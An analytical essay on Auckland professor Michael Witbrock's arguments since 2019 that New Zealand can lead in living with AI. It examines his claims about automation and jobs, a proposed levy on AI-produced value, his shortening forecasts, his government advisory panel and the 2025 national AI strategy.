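# Michael Witbrock on AI in New Zealand

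## 2019 to 2022: the case that a small country can lead

Michael Witbrock is a professor of computer science at the University of Auckland. Since 2019 he has argued in essays, lectures and interviews that New Zealand can show other countries how to live well with artificial intelligence (AI). Since June 2025 he has also chaired the panel that advises the country's public service on using it. The Department of Internal Affairs, in *Government Chief Digital Officer appoints AI Expert Advisory Panel* (2025), lists his honours degree in physiological psychology from the University of Otago and his computer science doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. According to HRNZ's *Michael Witbrock*, a speaker biography, he was later vice president for research at Cycorp, a company that gives computers explicit knowledge to reason with, and then a research manager at IBM. He returned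 to New Zealand in 2019 under a government scheme that paid for universities to recruit academics with commercial experience, as described in the Tertiary Education Commission's *Entrepreneurial Universities*. In the University of Auckland's announcement that June, the education minister, Chris Hipkins, put the investment at about $4 million for "research in this area".

Witbrock leads the NAOInstitute, a centre at Auckland for the study of natural, artificial and organisational intelligence. It includes the Strong AI Lab, which he founded as the Broad AI Lab. He sits on the executive council of the AI Forum, which the NAOInstitute's *Affiliated Research Groups* describes as bringing together New Zealand's AI community. He also co-founded and chairs the AI for Good Foundation, a charity that works towards the United Nations' development goals.

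Witbrock uses Aotearoa, the Māori name for New Zealand, alongside the English one. Māori base their claims to a say in government policy on Te Tiriti o Waitangi (the Treaty of Waitangi), the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. An iwi is a Māori tribe or people, the usual unit of collective Māori authority. Māori data sovereignty is the principle that Māori should govern the collection, storage and use of data about or from Māori. The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) leads digital policy across the public service and appointed the AI Expert Advisory Panel that Witbrock chairs. The national AI strategy is the government's July 2025 document, "New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: Investing with confidence". Light-touch regulation is the government's policy of relying on existing laws and voluntary principles instead of a new AI law. Local capability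 means the people, research, computing power and models that a country has at home rather than buys from abroad.

### The essay of August 2019

Two months after his appointment was announced, Witbrock published the first full version of his case, *Why it's ideal to delegate complex tasks to AI*, in the university's staff magazine. The article opens with a letter to the Christchurch *Press* of 13 June 1863 by the English writer Samuel Butler, who was then farming sheep in Canterbury.

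Butler signed the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, "Cellarius". He wrote it partly as a joke, supposing that the human race would love to see "a fertile union between two steam engines", but its reasoning is orderly. He argues that machines descend from the lever much as animals descend from simpler animals, and that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. He predicts that people, who keep adding to machines' power to regulate themselves, will end up as the inferior race. People will then be to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and the machines will treat them kindly because they need human labour for feeding, repair and reproduction. Butler ends by demanding that every machine be destroyed, and adds that if this is impossible, "the mischief is already done".

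Witbrock keeps Butler's idea that machines will evolve past human ability, and the hint that a war against this evolution might already be lost, but he drops the demand for the war. He uses Butler mainly as a local forerunner, and thinks it fitting that some of the progress should happen in the country where Butler's vision first flourished. That is a pleasant thought, but it is a weak reason for policy.

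Witbrock's main argument is about complexity. People can attend to only a few things at once, hold only so many concepts in mind, and communicate slowly. That is enough for everyday life, but biology, economies and large software systems are too complex to grasp this way, so people oversimplify them and, in his words, "all but guarantee mistakes". In his medical example, an AI system could take in the whole medical literature, the records of comparable patients and the genomes of both patient and pathogen, while teams of human experts contributed local knowledge, specialist judgement and care. Together they would design a treatment for one person's exact disease.

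Witbrock then makes an argument specific to New Zealand, based on its shortage of experts and workers. A small country is as complex as a large one but has far fewer people to spread across the specialisms. A large country may have 100 experts in a subject for which New Zealand "may have one, or none". New Zealand also lacks a flexible pool of workers, from software engineers and builders to fruit pickers, who can respond when needs change. Witbrock hoped that AI and robots could provide expertise and labour on a large country's scale.

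Witbrock has kept using this argument, with larger numbers. In a 2024 feature by the journalist Owen Poland, he imagined 5 million human "shareholders" with 115 million AI systems "filling all the gaps", or 23 for every person. Tech New Zealand's *Five AI Research Concepts Selected for National Platform Funding* (2025) describes a later University of Auckland project whose stated aim is to give 5 million New Zealanders 100 million AI assistants.

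The essay's best argument is probably that specialists are scarce in New Zealand. A country's range of problems does not shrink in proportion to its population, but its supply of specialists roughly does, so a machine that provides specialist judgement should be worth more per person in New Zealand than in the United States. This is a reason to adopt AI, but it applies equally to Estonia or Uruguay and does not suggest that New Zealand would adopt it first or use it best. The argument also fits awkwardly with the medical example, in which human specialists guide the machine. If the country has no expert in a subject, there may be nobody to notice when the AI is wrong.

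Witbrock adds that all this must happen without threatening the "material, social, and psychological" benefits that people now get from their roles. He does not work out how in the essay, but he suggests that New Zealand could explore moving from valuing people for their utility to valuing and rewarding their humanity, meaning things like their company, their part in cultural life and their care for the natural world. He believes the country is well suited to this because it combines social inclusion, quick uptake of technology, and technical and financial capability.

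Witbrock says little about what could go wrong apart from the threat to people's roles, and he mentions mitigating AI's risks without listing them. Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers who work on catastrophic risk and public health, treated benefits and harms more evenly, calling AI "a dual use technology of concern" with both beneficial and harmful uses. In public that year, Witbrock emphasised getting started. In October he appeared on RNZ, the public radio broadcaster, with Christopher Laing, head of AI in technology strategy at the accounting software company Xero. According to RNZ's summary, *AI* (2019), both guests wanted the country to stop fearing disruption and embrace the opportunities. The deadline in the programme's title, two years for New Zealand to get it right, came from Laing.

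### Work after usefulness

By April 2020 Witbrock had made the condition at the end of the essay central to his case. Gilbert Wong interviewed him for the University of Auckland profile *AI for everyone and the end of work as we know it*. Witbrock rejected the familiar reassurance that new kinds of work will replace the old, saying it "fundamentally misunderstands the goal of AI". That goal, he said, is to automate all mental tasks, including those of professors and reporters. If it succeeds, "everything we are useful for and necessary for will go away".

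This changes what the 2019 condition demands. If jobs survive, a government can protect what people get from them by protecting the jobs. If they do not, income, standing and companionship have to reach people by some other route. Witbrock's answer is that societies must treat people as valuable "because of their inherent value as human beings". He presents this as a return, on the ground that judging people by their usefulness is fairly recent in human history, though he offers Wong no evidence for the history. (It is also a bleaker starting point than Butler's. Butler's humans are safe because the machines still need them.)

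Witbrock gave Wong two reasons to think that machines will get that far. The first is what he calls bandwidth. People have a single thread of attention and unreliable memories, and computers need not have either limitation. The second is that humans are not that much more intelligent than other clever animals, such as dolphins or the kea (a New Zealand parrot). With so few examples of intelligence to go on, it would be odd if humans happened to be the upper limit.

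The system he had in mind was Broad AI, a term he credits to Bowen Zhou, a former colleague at IBM. It means AI that can reason across many subjects and reuse what it learns, rather than AI built for one task. Such a system was some way off. In *Learning to Reason*, the abstract for a seminar at Otago in November 2019, Witbrock noted that the question-answering programs of the day mostly picked out a passage as the answer or linked a few extracted facts in a short chain. They did not break a problem into parts, solve the parts and combine the results. His lab planned to teach them to do this by combining machine learning with the older, rule-based tradition he had worked in at Cycorp. The long-term goal was human-level AI, which he and others also call general or strong AI, and which would match people across most mental tasks.

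Witbrock was careful about dates. The 2019 essay, written 156 years after Butler's letter, calls it "all but certain" that broad and then general AI will arrive within another 156 years, "probably much sooner". Wong reported that Witbrock expected a benign version of HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "well before the end of the 21st century". These very loose bounds had tightened four years later, when an interview by Watson carried the headline *AI expert says human displacement likely in 10 years* (2024). Even in 2020, Witbrock did not think the loose dates were a reason to wait. The abstract of his public lecture that September, printed by the university in *AI evokes both excitement and fear* (2020), places the paths to dystopia "near at hand" and refers to Aotearoa's potential to secure a good outcome.

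Other New Zealand academics were much less sure how AI would affect work. James Maclaurin, co-director of Otago's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy, told Royal Society Te Apārangi, the national academy, that nobody can usefully predict how many jobs there will be in 20 years. In May 2021 he and colleagues published a report on AI and jobs. According to the university's summary, they left open whether AI would mostly assist workers or push them into low-paid work, and looked for policies that would help in both cases. They favoured a shorter working week, with government subsidies in jobs such as nursing where fewer hours would otherwise mean less pay. They thought a universal basic income was "probably unaffordable". According to Wong's profile, one party had raised that idea at the previous election.

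If Witbrock is right about the goal of AI and researchers reach it, a four-day week is only a stopgap. But his account doesn't address whether the profits would stay in New Zealand or go to companies like Google and Facebook, a question Maclaurin of the Otago group had raised. Rewarding people for their humanity costs money, and a country that rents its AI from abroad may not collect the profits to pay for it.

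### What early reform shows

Witbrock bases his view that New Zealand could manage the change on the country's history. The 2019 essay credits it with leading the world in fair wages, votes for women and, "very imperfectly, mitigating colonisation". Wong's profile gives a longer list that includes gay marriage and trans rights. It omits the caveat about colonisation, and Wong instead paraphrases Witbrock as citing "unique ways to respond to the legacy of colonialism". "We have always done things earlier," Witbrock told Wong, so New Zealand might handle AI better than others and "show the world how we do it".

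He added that New Zealand is small, well educated and receptive to technology, and that its welfare and public health systems cushion anyone who fails, whereas young American founders tend to rely on wealthy parents. He wanted an active campaign to recruit innovators and entrepreneurs from overseas, with easier entry for those likely to make a real impact. He also wanted a search for gifted children at home, saying there was "no excuse" for missing them in a population under 5 million. Witbrock himself had returned through a recruitment scheme of this kind, which took applications only between 2017 and 2019 and has since closed.

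The word "always" is too strong. New Zealand women won the vote in 1893, before women in any other self-governing country, but same-sex couples could not marry there until 2013, twelve years after the Netherlands allowed it. More importantly, these reforms changed domestic law, which Parliament could do alone. They are evidence that New Zealand is willing to change its own institutions, but not that it can influence a technology that companies elsewhere design, train and sell.

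Benjamin Liu, a senior lecturer at the University of Auckland Business School, said in the same 2024 feature in which Witbrock spoke of 115 million AI systems that he did not think anything New Zealand does will "have any substantial impact on the future of AI". Liu was talking about regulation, not answering Witbrock directly. He wanted a proper legal framework, but he expected lawmakers to stay several steps behind industry and could not see governments agreeing on anything meaningful. Still, if he is right, many of the ways New Zealand might lead are out of reach.

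The best reply is in Witbrock's own wording. In the essay, he says New Zealand is suited to "discovering how to use AI for societal wellbeing". In Poland's feature, the advantage is in "integrating AI effectively into the way we do things". In 2025, as the University of Auckland reported in *University AI expert Witbrock tapped by government for advice*, he again said that the countries which work out how to integrate AI will probably gain most. On this reading, a country leads by how its society uses AI, wherever the AI comes from. The historical argument still works in that case, because Parliament does control tax, welfare, schooling and the conduct of government agencies. But the essay also calls for New Zealand to help "develop, adopt and guide" increasingly capable AI, and Liu's objection still applies to developing and guiding it.

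Evidence on whether New Zealand was leading even in the use of AI is mixed. *Highlights Te Tau 2019*, the national academy's review of its year, called the country world-leading in government because most agencies were already using AI, but that measures uptake rather than results. In 2020 New Zealand was the sponsor government for the World Economic Forum's project *Reimagining Regulation for the Age of AI*. This gave it a real role in international work on AI regulation, though sponsoring a project is much less than having other governments adopt its approach. When the national AI strategy appeared, Andhov (2025), in *New Zealand's Strategy on AI*, pointed out that no other OECD country had taken as long to produce one.

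Leading by example also takes time. British women got the vote on equal terms with men in 1928, 35 years after women in New Zealand did. An example of how to live with AI would have to spread much faster to matter to other countries, and Witbrock does not say how it would.

Liu (2025) has since argued, in *Now's our chance to lead on AI regulation*, that New Zealand could be the first to require every government agency to disclose its use of AI in full. Other places had taken tentative steps towards such openness, he wrote, and New Zealand could go further by changing only its domestic law.

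## 2023 and 2024: explaining AI to the public after ChatGPT

In the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Witbrock explained AI to radio listeners, retired people, alumni and technology readers. His basic argument stayed the same, but the dates he predicted moved closer, and he began to talk about particular jobs, tax and safety.

On 22 February 2023, just back from an AI conference in the United States, Witbrock appeared on RNZ's morning programme *Nine to Noon*. According to RNZ's summary, *AI gathers pace* (2023), he told listeners that AI was like "google on steroids" and that they should expect far more disruption than social media caused in its early years. Three months later the same programme interviewed Jeffrey Watumull, who had written a *New York Times* article with Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts arguing that ChatGPT is not true intelligence. According to RNZ,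 they thought that such programs could not replicate how people reason and use language. Witbrock's warning could hold even if they were right, because it depends on what AI can do, and a program that reasons nothing like a person might still do the work of a call centre.

In May 2023 Witbrock spoke in Warkworth, a town north of Auckland, to a science group of the University of the Third Age, a learning network for retired people. The local report, *Systems are doing it for themselves*, gives his clearest account of what had changed. He said AI used to mean whatever people programmed machines to do, now meant whatever people could train a computer to do, and would next mean whatever a computer could teach itself. "Ten years ago, we thought AI would be doing boring tasks," he said, but it had turned out to be good at creative ones. PMCSA, the office of the prime minister's chief science adviser,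 had made the same mistake when it looked 20 years ahead and expected machines to take the dull and dangerous work and leave originality to people.

He also put numbers on his older argument about bandwidth. He said he was speaking to his audience at about 100 bits a second, the speed of a 1978 modem, while one optical fibre could carry more than every human being speaking at once. The comparison is correct, since 8 billion people speaking at that rate would produce 800 gigabits a second, well within a modern fibre's capacity. He concluded that computers can share knowledge fast enough to understand molecular biology but people cannot, and said he would be surprised if any disease still threatened humans in 30 years. Bandwidth alone doesn't support that prediction, because biologists also have to run experiments and trials, and cells and patients take time to respond.

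The audience raised war and elections. Witbrock said there was no evidence that AI had made wars more dangerous. He called killer robots "a serious question", but was not sure AI made much difference in a world that already has nuclear weapons. On elections, he said that Donald Trump became popular without AI and that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that misused Facebook users' data, had not been decisive. He conceded that AI can produce very convincing material.

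These answers about the past don't address the worry about what came next. Trump first won six years before ChatGPT existed. Nuclear weapons determine how bad a war can get, but they have little bearing on how an army picks targets in a smaller one. A year later, Poland cited claims that Israel had used an AI-powered database called Lavender to help identify people to attack.

Poland's feature in the university magazine *Ingenio* in May 2024 added the productivity argument. In his TechDay interview that June, Witbrock described the order in which jobs would be lost and ranked applying AI to biomedicine ahead of "everything else". He was much more confident about biomedicine than his evidence justified. To cure cancer, he told Watson, all you have to do is work out the original form of a patient's DNA and rewrite every cell to match it. This describes the goal but not how to edit trillions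 of cells inside a living body. The last of the five appearances, the University of Auckland's *The architects of AI*, came out in December 2024 and was the first to include a proposal for paying for the transition.

### What the TechDay headline got wrong

The technology publisher TechDay headlined Watson's interview "AI expert says human displacement likely in 10 years". The teaser in *Michael Witbrock stories*, on TechDay's site IT Brief New Zealand, makes the stronger claim that AI "could significantly displace all human jobs within the next 10 years".

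The article does not quote Witbrock saying either thing. Watson gives the figure of five to ten years for a different claim, paraphrased from Witbrock, that AI systems could by then show intelligence comparable to people's. The quoted remarks about jobs have no date. Witbrock saw "a strong possibility" that clerical tasks would go first and physical ones afterwards, and said that call-centre workers could not expect their roles to last. He told people who feared for their jobs to "start advocating", and called for systems to soften the effect. Watson's opening sentence also says only that AI could displace workers if people manage it badly.

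The headline has some basis. If machines match people within a decade, and if, as Witbrock had said in 2020, the purpose of AI is to automate all mental work, many workers should eventually be displaced. But for that to happen within the same ten years, employers would have to buy the machines and reorganise around them almost as soon as they exist. In a comment to the Science Media Centre's *Disruptive tech and the future of work*, Witbrock had himself agreed with the Productivity Commission, then a government advisory body, that the benefits and costs of new technology tend to appear more slowly than its developers imagine.

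### Why past adaptation may be no guide

In the University of Auckland profile, Witbrock again rejected the reassurance that workers will adapt to AI as they did to earlier machines. "I think exactly not," he said. He explained his reasoning more fully in his comment to the Science Media Centre on a draft report in which the Commission expected technology to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next 10 to 15 years.

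Earlier machines each took over only some human abilities. When engines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed judgement, language or dexterity. Witbrock thinks AI differs even from electricity or the internet because its developers are trying to build a "universal technology", one that can do every practical task a person can. He asked what "hidden new human capability" new jobs would draw on if the developers succeed with mental tasks, physical tasks and tasks that combine the two.

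Pointing to the Industrial Revolution doesn't answer this question, but there are two other replies. One is that people may want a human for some work, such as care or live performance, however well a machine does it. The other comes from the economics of trade: even if AI is better at everything, it makes sense to use a limited supply of AI where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. That could preserve jobs, but it doesn't guarantee that they pay a living wage, and this reply weakens as computing gets cheaper. Witbrock's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about income than as a claim that nobody will have anything to do.

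His sequence, clerical work and then physical work, has some support. The Spinoff's *Which jobs are most at risk* (2026) lists more than 80 occupations whose core tasks AI could automate, according to the consultancy Deloitte in Australia. Clerks, receptionists and call-centre workers make up much of the list, but it also includes software programmers and engineering managers, so the risk is not limited to routine work.

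### A 39% levy

In the December profile, Witbrock suggested gradually raising income support or taxing what AI systems produce, so that people have other income if wages shrink. The tax could pay for the support. He said the government already takes up to 39% of what a person receives, and could take "39 or 40%" of the added value that an AI system produces in a person's place. He added that he is "not an economist".

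If an employer pays someone $80,000 a year for a job that an AI system can do for $10,000, the saving is $70,000. A 39% levy on that saving takes $27,300, so the employer pays $37,300, a little under half the old cost. Because the levy takes only a share of the saving, it can never make the AI more expensive than the person. This matches Witbrock's aim that AI should be much cheaper than human labour without its cost having to fall "to zero".

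The government would also lose the worker's income tax. At the rates in Inland Revenue's *Tax rates for individuals*, the tax on $80,000 is $16,277.50, or about 20%. The levy would cover this and leave $11,022.50, but that would replace only about a sixth of the roughly $63,700 in after-tax pay the worker has lost.

The company tax rate is 28%, according to Calculate.co.nz's *NZ tax rates*. If the employer is a company and keeps the whole $70,000 as profit, it would owe an extra $19,600 without any new levy, which is more than the lost income tax. A levy would matter more where the saving never appears as taxable profit in New Zealand. If the AI supplier is a foreign company with few competitors and raises its price from $10,000 to $60,000, the saving drops to $20,000 and the levy to $7,800, and most of the money goes abroad.

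Ali Knott, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington who co-wrote a 2021 study of AI and work, has the same worry. In one scenario Knott described to The Spinoff, many people lose their jobs, but New Zealand-owned companies do the automating, so the government can redistribute some of the profits. In the "bad scenario", just as many people lose their jobs and all the profits go offshore. The government would collect Witbrock's levy from the local employer, which gives it an advantage here over a tax on AI companies' profits. But the government could collect only on what the employer still saved after paying the foreign supplier.

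Measuring "added value" is also a problem. The simple calculation in my example works only if one AI system replaces one person with a known salary.

A new business that never employed anyone has no earlier wage bill for comparison. If AI does a tenth of each of ten people's work, no job disappears, and tax officials would have to estimate the value of the hours saved. Employers would also have an incentive to attribute the saving to ordinary software.

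### Comparing AI with people

Witbrock accepts that some safety concerns are valid, but he rejects the idea that every use of AI must be 100% safe before anyone deploys it. He argued in the University of Auckland profile that people run most existing systems, and that those systems often cause unintended harm, which minorities feel most. He prefers to call AI's tendency to make things up confabulation, and describes it as "something humans do all the time".

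This is a sound rule for choosing between two systems. If doctors miss 10% of cases of a disease and a program misses 5%, it makes little sense to refuse the program until it misses none.

An error rate does not show whether the same people are wrongly rejected each time. If recruiters at 100 employers each wrongly turn away 5% of good applicants, all for different reasons, someone rejected by one will probably get past the next. If all 100 employers instead buy the same screening program, which wrongly rejects only 3%, they make fewer mistakes but reject the same people every time, so those people can't get a job at any of the 100.

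Poland's feature includes a real case in which an Amazon system for filtering CVs eliminated women because its training records favoured men. This partly supports Witbrock, since the bias began with human decisions. But a filter can apply that bias to every application, not only those one recruiter reads.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when a program screens job applicants. An employer can ask a recruiter to explain a decision, but the program's developer, its seller and the employer using it can each blame one of the others. Gehan Gunasekara, who teaches commercial law at Auckland, told Poland that the Privacy Act covers personal information fed into an AI system but gives less control over its output, such as job assessments. Gunasekara also did not think human review would always be practical when thousands of people apply for one job. Witbrock's comparison with people is still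 valid, but it has to include who is harmed by the errors and who is accountable for them.

### Five million people and 115 million AI systems

In Poland's feature, Witbrock said that his 5 million "shareholders" and 115 million AI systems, 23 for each person, could make New Zealand "the most productive country in the world". About a month later, he told Watson the figure was 100 million "virtual people", or 20 for each person. Neither number seems to be an actual estimate, so the difference hardly matters.

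The resources needed to run 115 million systems depend on what counts as a system. Giving each person 23 chatbot accounts would be easy, but those accounts would not do the work of 23 people. Systems that work all day need computing power, and if each one drew 100 watts, 115 million of them would need 11.5 gigawatts, roughly twice New Zealand's average electricity generation. The true figure could be much lower because one processor can serve many users and chips keep improving, but at anything near that scale, many of the systems would probably run in other countries.

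"Shareholders" is therefore the most important word in the quotation, because shareholders get an income from what they own, whether or not they work. If New Zealanders owned the 115 million systems, the productivity argument would also answer the jobs argument. But Witbrock does not say how they would come to own them, and renting AI from a foreign company would not give them a share in it. Gunasekara made a similar point about data. The government's "cloud first" policy lets foreign companies offer cheap services and profit from the New Zealand data they collect, and Gunasekara doubted that the government would get any of that value.

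### His forecasts, checked against late 2026

The dates Witbrock gave moved much closer between 2019 and 2024. The first row below comes from the University of Auckland's *AI for good* (2019), which announced his appointment.

| Date | What he expected | When | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Major developments in AI | "coming decades" | His |
| August 2019 | General AI | By 2175, "probably much sooner" | His |
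| April 2020 | A real version of HAL | Well before 2100 | The interviewer's |
| May 2023 | AI that can administer whole corporations | By 2100, probably sooner | His |
| June 2024 | Intelligence comparable to people's | 2029 to 2034 | Watson's |
| December 2024 | The social change that AI brings | 2029 to 2034 | His |

The table makes the shift in his views look larger than it was, because the rows do not all describe the same event and his early forecasts give outer limits rather than best guesses. Still, he moved a long way in little more than a year and a half, from "by the end of the century" to "five to ten years". The later forecasts also imply much more urgent work for government, which could wait to see what happens to wages if it had until 2100 but needs to start designing its taxes if it has only until 2034.

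Advances in what AI can do since then favour the shorter dates. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its new model had reached 41.3%. That model still fell short on more than half of the projects, and the test covers only freelance computer work, which excludes physical jobs and most of what people do for one another at work. But a sixteenfold rise in 13 months makes a forecast of 2029 to 2034 look reasonable, perhaps even cautious.

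Employment in New Zealand has changed much less. Nearly 10,000 businesses with six or more employees answered a government survey in June and July 2026. *AI Has Not Changed How Many People Businesses Employ* (Strydom, 2026) reports that 52% were using AI, and 88% of those said it had not affected their overall employment. Results abroad are similar. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), about 90% of firms reported no effect over three years.

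However, 46% of the New Zealand businesses using AI said it had automated tasks that their workers used to do, and 24% said it had created new ones. Witbrock's levy would be hardest to calculate in this situation, where the savings are spread across jobs that still exist.

In an Ipsos survey of 32 countries reported by The Spinoff, 58% of New Zealanders thought AI would harm the job market over the next three to five years, making them the most pessimistic of all. News Wire's *New Zealand unemployment rises to 5.7%, highest since 2015* (2026) reports that unemployment reached 5.7% in the September quarter of 2026, but that figure doesn't distinguish the effect of AI from that of a weak economy.

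Edmunds (2026) reported in *Youth unemployment at 'crisis level' and AI may mean recovery is tough* that unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds had reached 25.3%. The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research did not blame AI for this, but thought that economic recovery alone was unlikely to fix it and that AI added to the uncertainty. If AI starts to reduce employment, young people may be affected first, through junior jobs that employers never advertise. Surveys could miss this, because a business that has dismissed nobody may well report no change.

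## 2025 and 2026: government adviser during the argument over strategy and regulation

In mid-2025 Witbrock went from telling the public what AI might do to advising officials on how to use it. The GCDO named him chair of the AI Expert Advisory Panel on 30 June. Cabinet approved the national AI strategy the same day, according to the minute released as the Cabinet Office's *Going for Growth* (2025). The government published the strategy on 8 July. The panel therefore came too late to shape the strategy, which in any case is mostly about private business.

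### What the panel can do

Witbrock is one of the panel's six members. The others are the privacy consultant Frith Tweedie, Kiwibank's chief digital and technology officer Paul Littlefair, Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato's AI institute, David Shanks of Inland Revenue, and David Downs, who runs New Zealand Story, an agency that promotes the country abroad. The Department of Internal Affairs says their terms last up to two years, so the terms should end by mid-2027 unless the GCDO renews them.

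The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) decides what the panel works on, and can ask the panel or a single member to analyse a technical question or review an agency's AI project. The Policy Hub at Victoria University of Wellington is the panel's secretariat, and its *Artificial Intelligence* also lists helping the GCDO with communication and connecting it to other AI experts among the panel's duties. This remit does not let the panel investigate an agency on its own initiative or stop a system it thinks is unsafe. According to the GCDO's *GCDO appoints AI panel to guide responsible AI use in public service*, the public service's use of AI will reflect the views of the government and the GCDO, not those of individual members. Readers therefore can't infer Witbrock's views from government decisions.

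It is hard to tell what the panel has done since, because the Policy Hub lists no publications by it. The Hub has advised the GCDO on an assurance model, a system for checking agencies' use of AI, and has tested Microsoft's Copilot for drafting replies to ministers' letters, but it describes both as its own projects. The panel reports to one official, so it could be active without publishing anything, but outsiders cannot see what Witbrock and his colleagues recommended or whether anyone acted on it.

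When the University of Auckland announced Witbrock's appointment to the panel, it quoted his remark that people in countries which integrate AI well "will benefit most and most rapidly". He had made the remark to a staff forum earlier in the year, not as a programme for the panel or a comment on the strategy. According to the university's paraphrase, he also told the forum that superhuman minds and "civilisational impacts" seemed to be on the way. The panel's remit is much narrower than that forecast. It covers how government agencies use AI, but not tax, wages or the other questions that Witbrock had raised in 2024.

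### A smaller public service

Between August 2025 and February 2026, Cabinet transferred the GCDO's function and the central digital office, renamed the Government Digital Delivery Agency, to the Public Service Commissioner. The commissioner then asked three outside reviewers for a rapid assessment, published in *Delivering Digital Government* (Littlewood, Gray and Crockett, 2026).

The reviewers were harsh about the central office, which had 170 staff and cost $42 million a year. Agencies did not think it gave them the expert support they needed, and one agency leader complained that its advisers "just helped us to admire the problem". The reviewers wanted to limit the office to strategy, standards, assurance, major purchasing and building skills, and let agencies run projects. They suggested AI for government as one of a few shared projects, each led by one agency.

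The review took three weeks and relied heavily on interviews, so it is better evidence of agencies' frustration than of its causes. If the government follows the review, a panel of experts could still be useful, since outsiders can help with standards and assurance. But the panel's advice reaches agencies through the central office, and if agencies don't value that office, a good recommendation from Witbrock may have little effect.

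The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* reports that the government also plans to cut another 8,700 public service jobs, and that the finance minister, Nicola Willis, who announced the plans, was optimistic that AI would help make up for the lost staff. The timing matters for the panel because an agency that still has its staff can test an AI system against them and drop it if it does worse. If a reviewer finds a serious fault after the staff have gone, the agency has to choose between a faulty service and a much slower one.

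### The national AI strategy

The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) wrote the strategy. Its main purpose is to get private companies to use more AI. MBIE's *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites surveys in which 67% of larger businesses used some form of AI in 2024, but 68% of small and medium-sized businesses had no plans to use it. In Australia, 38% of small and medium-sized businesses had no such plans.

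Light-touch regulation relies on existing privacy, consumer protection and human rights laws, which the government says it can update "as and when needed". In reply to an official information request, MBIE (2025) explained that Cabinet had decided in June 2024 that it preferred this approach to a standalone AI Act. MBIE's example is the Biometric Privacy Code, which the Privacy Commissioner issued in 2025 under the Privacy Act to govern technologies such as facial recognition.

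The strategy introduced no new laws or funding. Shane Reti, the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, called it "symbolically important" in his office's Cabinet paper, *Going for Growth* (2025). He noted that having a strategy counts in a country's favour in international rankings of AI readiness. New Zealand was 40th of 188 countries in one such ranking and 35th of 36 in another.

Reti's foreword uses a much bigger estimate, that generative AI could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038, or more than 15% of GDP. It comes from Microsoft, which sells generative AI, and the consultancy Accenture. The Cabinet paper gives it as "up to $75 billion", which is an upper limit rather than a forecast. The paper also cites the same research as finding that AI could free 275 hours per worker each year, about 15% of the roughly 1,800 hours a full-time employee works. That is close to the estimated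 rise in GDP. If saved time is the main source of the gain, employers would have to turn most of those hours into equally valuable work. If they cut the hours instead, the country would produce about the same amount with fewer paid workers.

Two other claims in the strategy have weak support. Knott traced their sources in a set of seminar slides, *NZ's AI Strategy*. The first claim is that businesses invest more in AI when they trust government rules to stay stable, but Knott could not find this in the American congressional report the strategy cites. The second is that countries with clear AI strategies consistently outperform others. Its source, a Brookings Institution report, credited New Zealand with a national AI strategy in 2023, when the country had none. MBIE staff used AI for research and drafting, with officials checking the results, and Knott asked whether they had "really" checked.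 The errors leave the policy's central argument about business confidence without much evidence, though they don't prove the policy wrong.

### Adopting AI or building it

The strategy favours using AI over developing foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. MBIE reasons that these models often cost hundreds of millions of dollars, need enormous datasets that big technology companies control, and benefit from scale, so New Zealand should become a "sophisticated" adopter instead. In *Govt’s ‘light touch’ AI strategy aims to boost private investment* (Mace, 2025), Reti similarly said that the country can't be expected to build its own models but can lead in developing responsible frameworks.

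Witbrock had said in 2024 that New Zealand has "a real capability to contribute to fundamental AI research". The two positions are compatible, because research and building a commercial model are different activities. A university group can invent a better way for models to reason, test it on a small model and publish it. A company overseas can then use it at full scale. The strategy says that a focus on adoption "does not preclude" AI research. It also mentions WEKA, a machine-learning toolkit that the University of Waikato released in 1996 and that more than 25,000 publications have since referenced.

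Leaving room for research does not guarantee funding for it, though. The government's first $71 million for advanced technology went to a platform for superconductors, magnets and related materials. Under the strategy, the Marsden Fund, the main source of money for researchers' own ideas, would support new uses of AI in fields such as biomedicine and quantum physics. That would more clearly help a biologist who wants to use AI than someone in Witbrock's lab who is trying to make AI reason better.

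Adrian Clark, an associate professor at the University of Canterbury, partly agreed with the government. In the Science Media Centre's *NZ’s first national AI strategy released*, Clark supported adopting generative AI rather than building it, but thought New Zealand could still compete internationally in other AI research. Clark's distinction seems better than the strategy's. New Zealand can't afford to build a rival to ChatGPT, but the New Zealand media organisation Te Hiku Media has already built a speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language.

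Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington, is a persistent critic of the strategy, but he told Tribe (2026), in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, that New Zealand "can't compete to build these huge models" and should be a critical and responsible adopter.

Adoption still requires some local capability. Littlewood and colleagues describe a large government agency that had to use AI tools running in Australian data centres because the vendor thought one agency's demand was too small to justify installing the computing power in New Zealand. An adopter with no say over where its systems run has little bargaining power over price or data. Knott's slides discuss the related problem of keeping successful AI companies in New Zealand ownership, and mention government purchasing and a sovereign wealth fund as possible tools. The fund would be one way for citizens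 to become the "shareholders" Witbrock imagined.

### What the drafts show

Lensen used the Official Information Act to obtain earlier drafts of MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The May 2025 draft was more ambitious about research than the version published two months later. "Strengthening AI research & development" was the first of its five principles, and its vision was for more organisations to "use, deploy and design AI". The draft also gave some support to Witbrock's claim about research, ranking New Zealand 24th in the world for AI publications per head in 2023 and 12th for citations.

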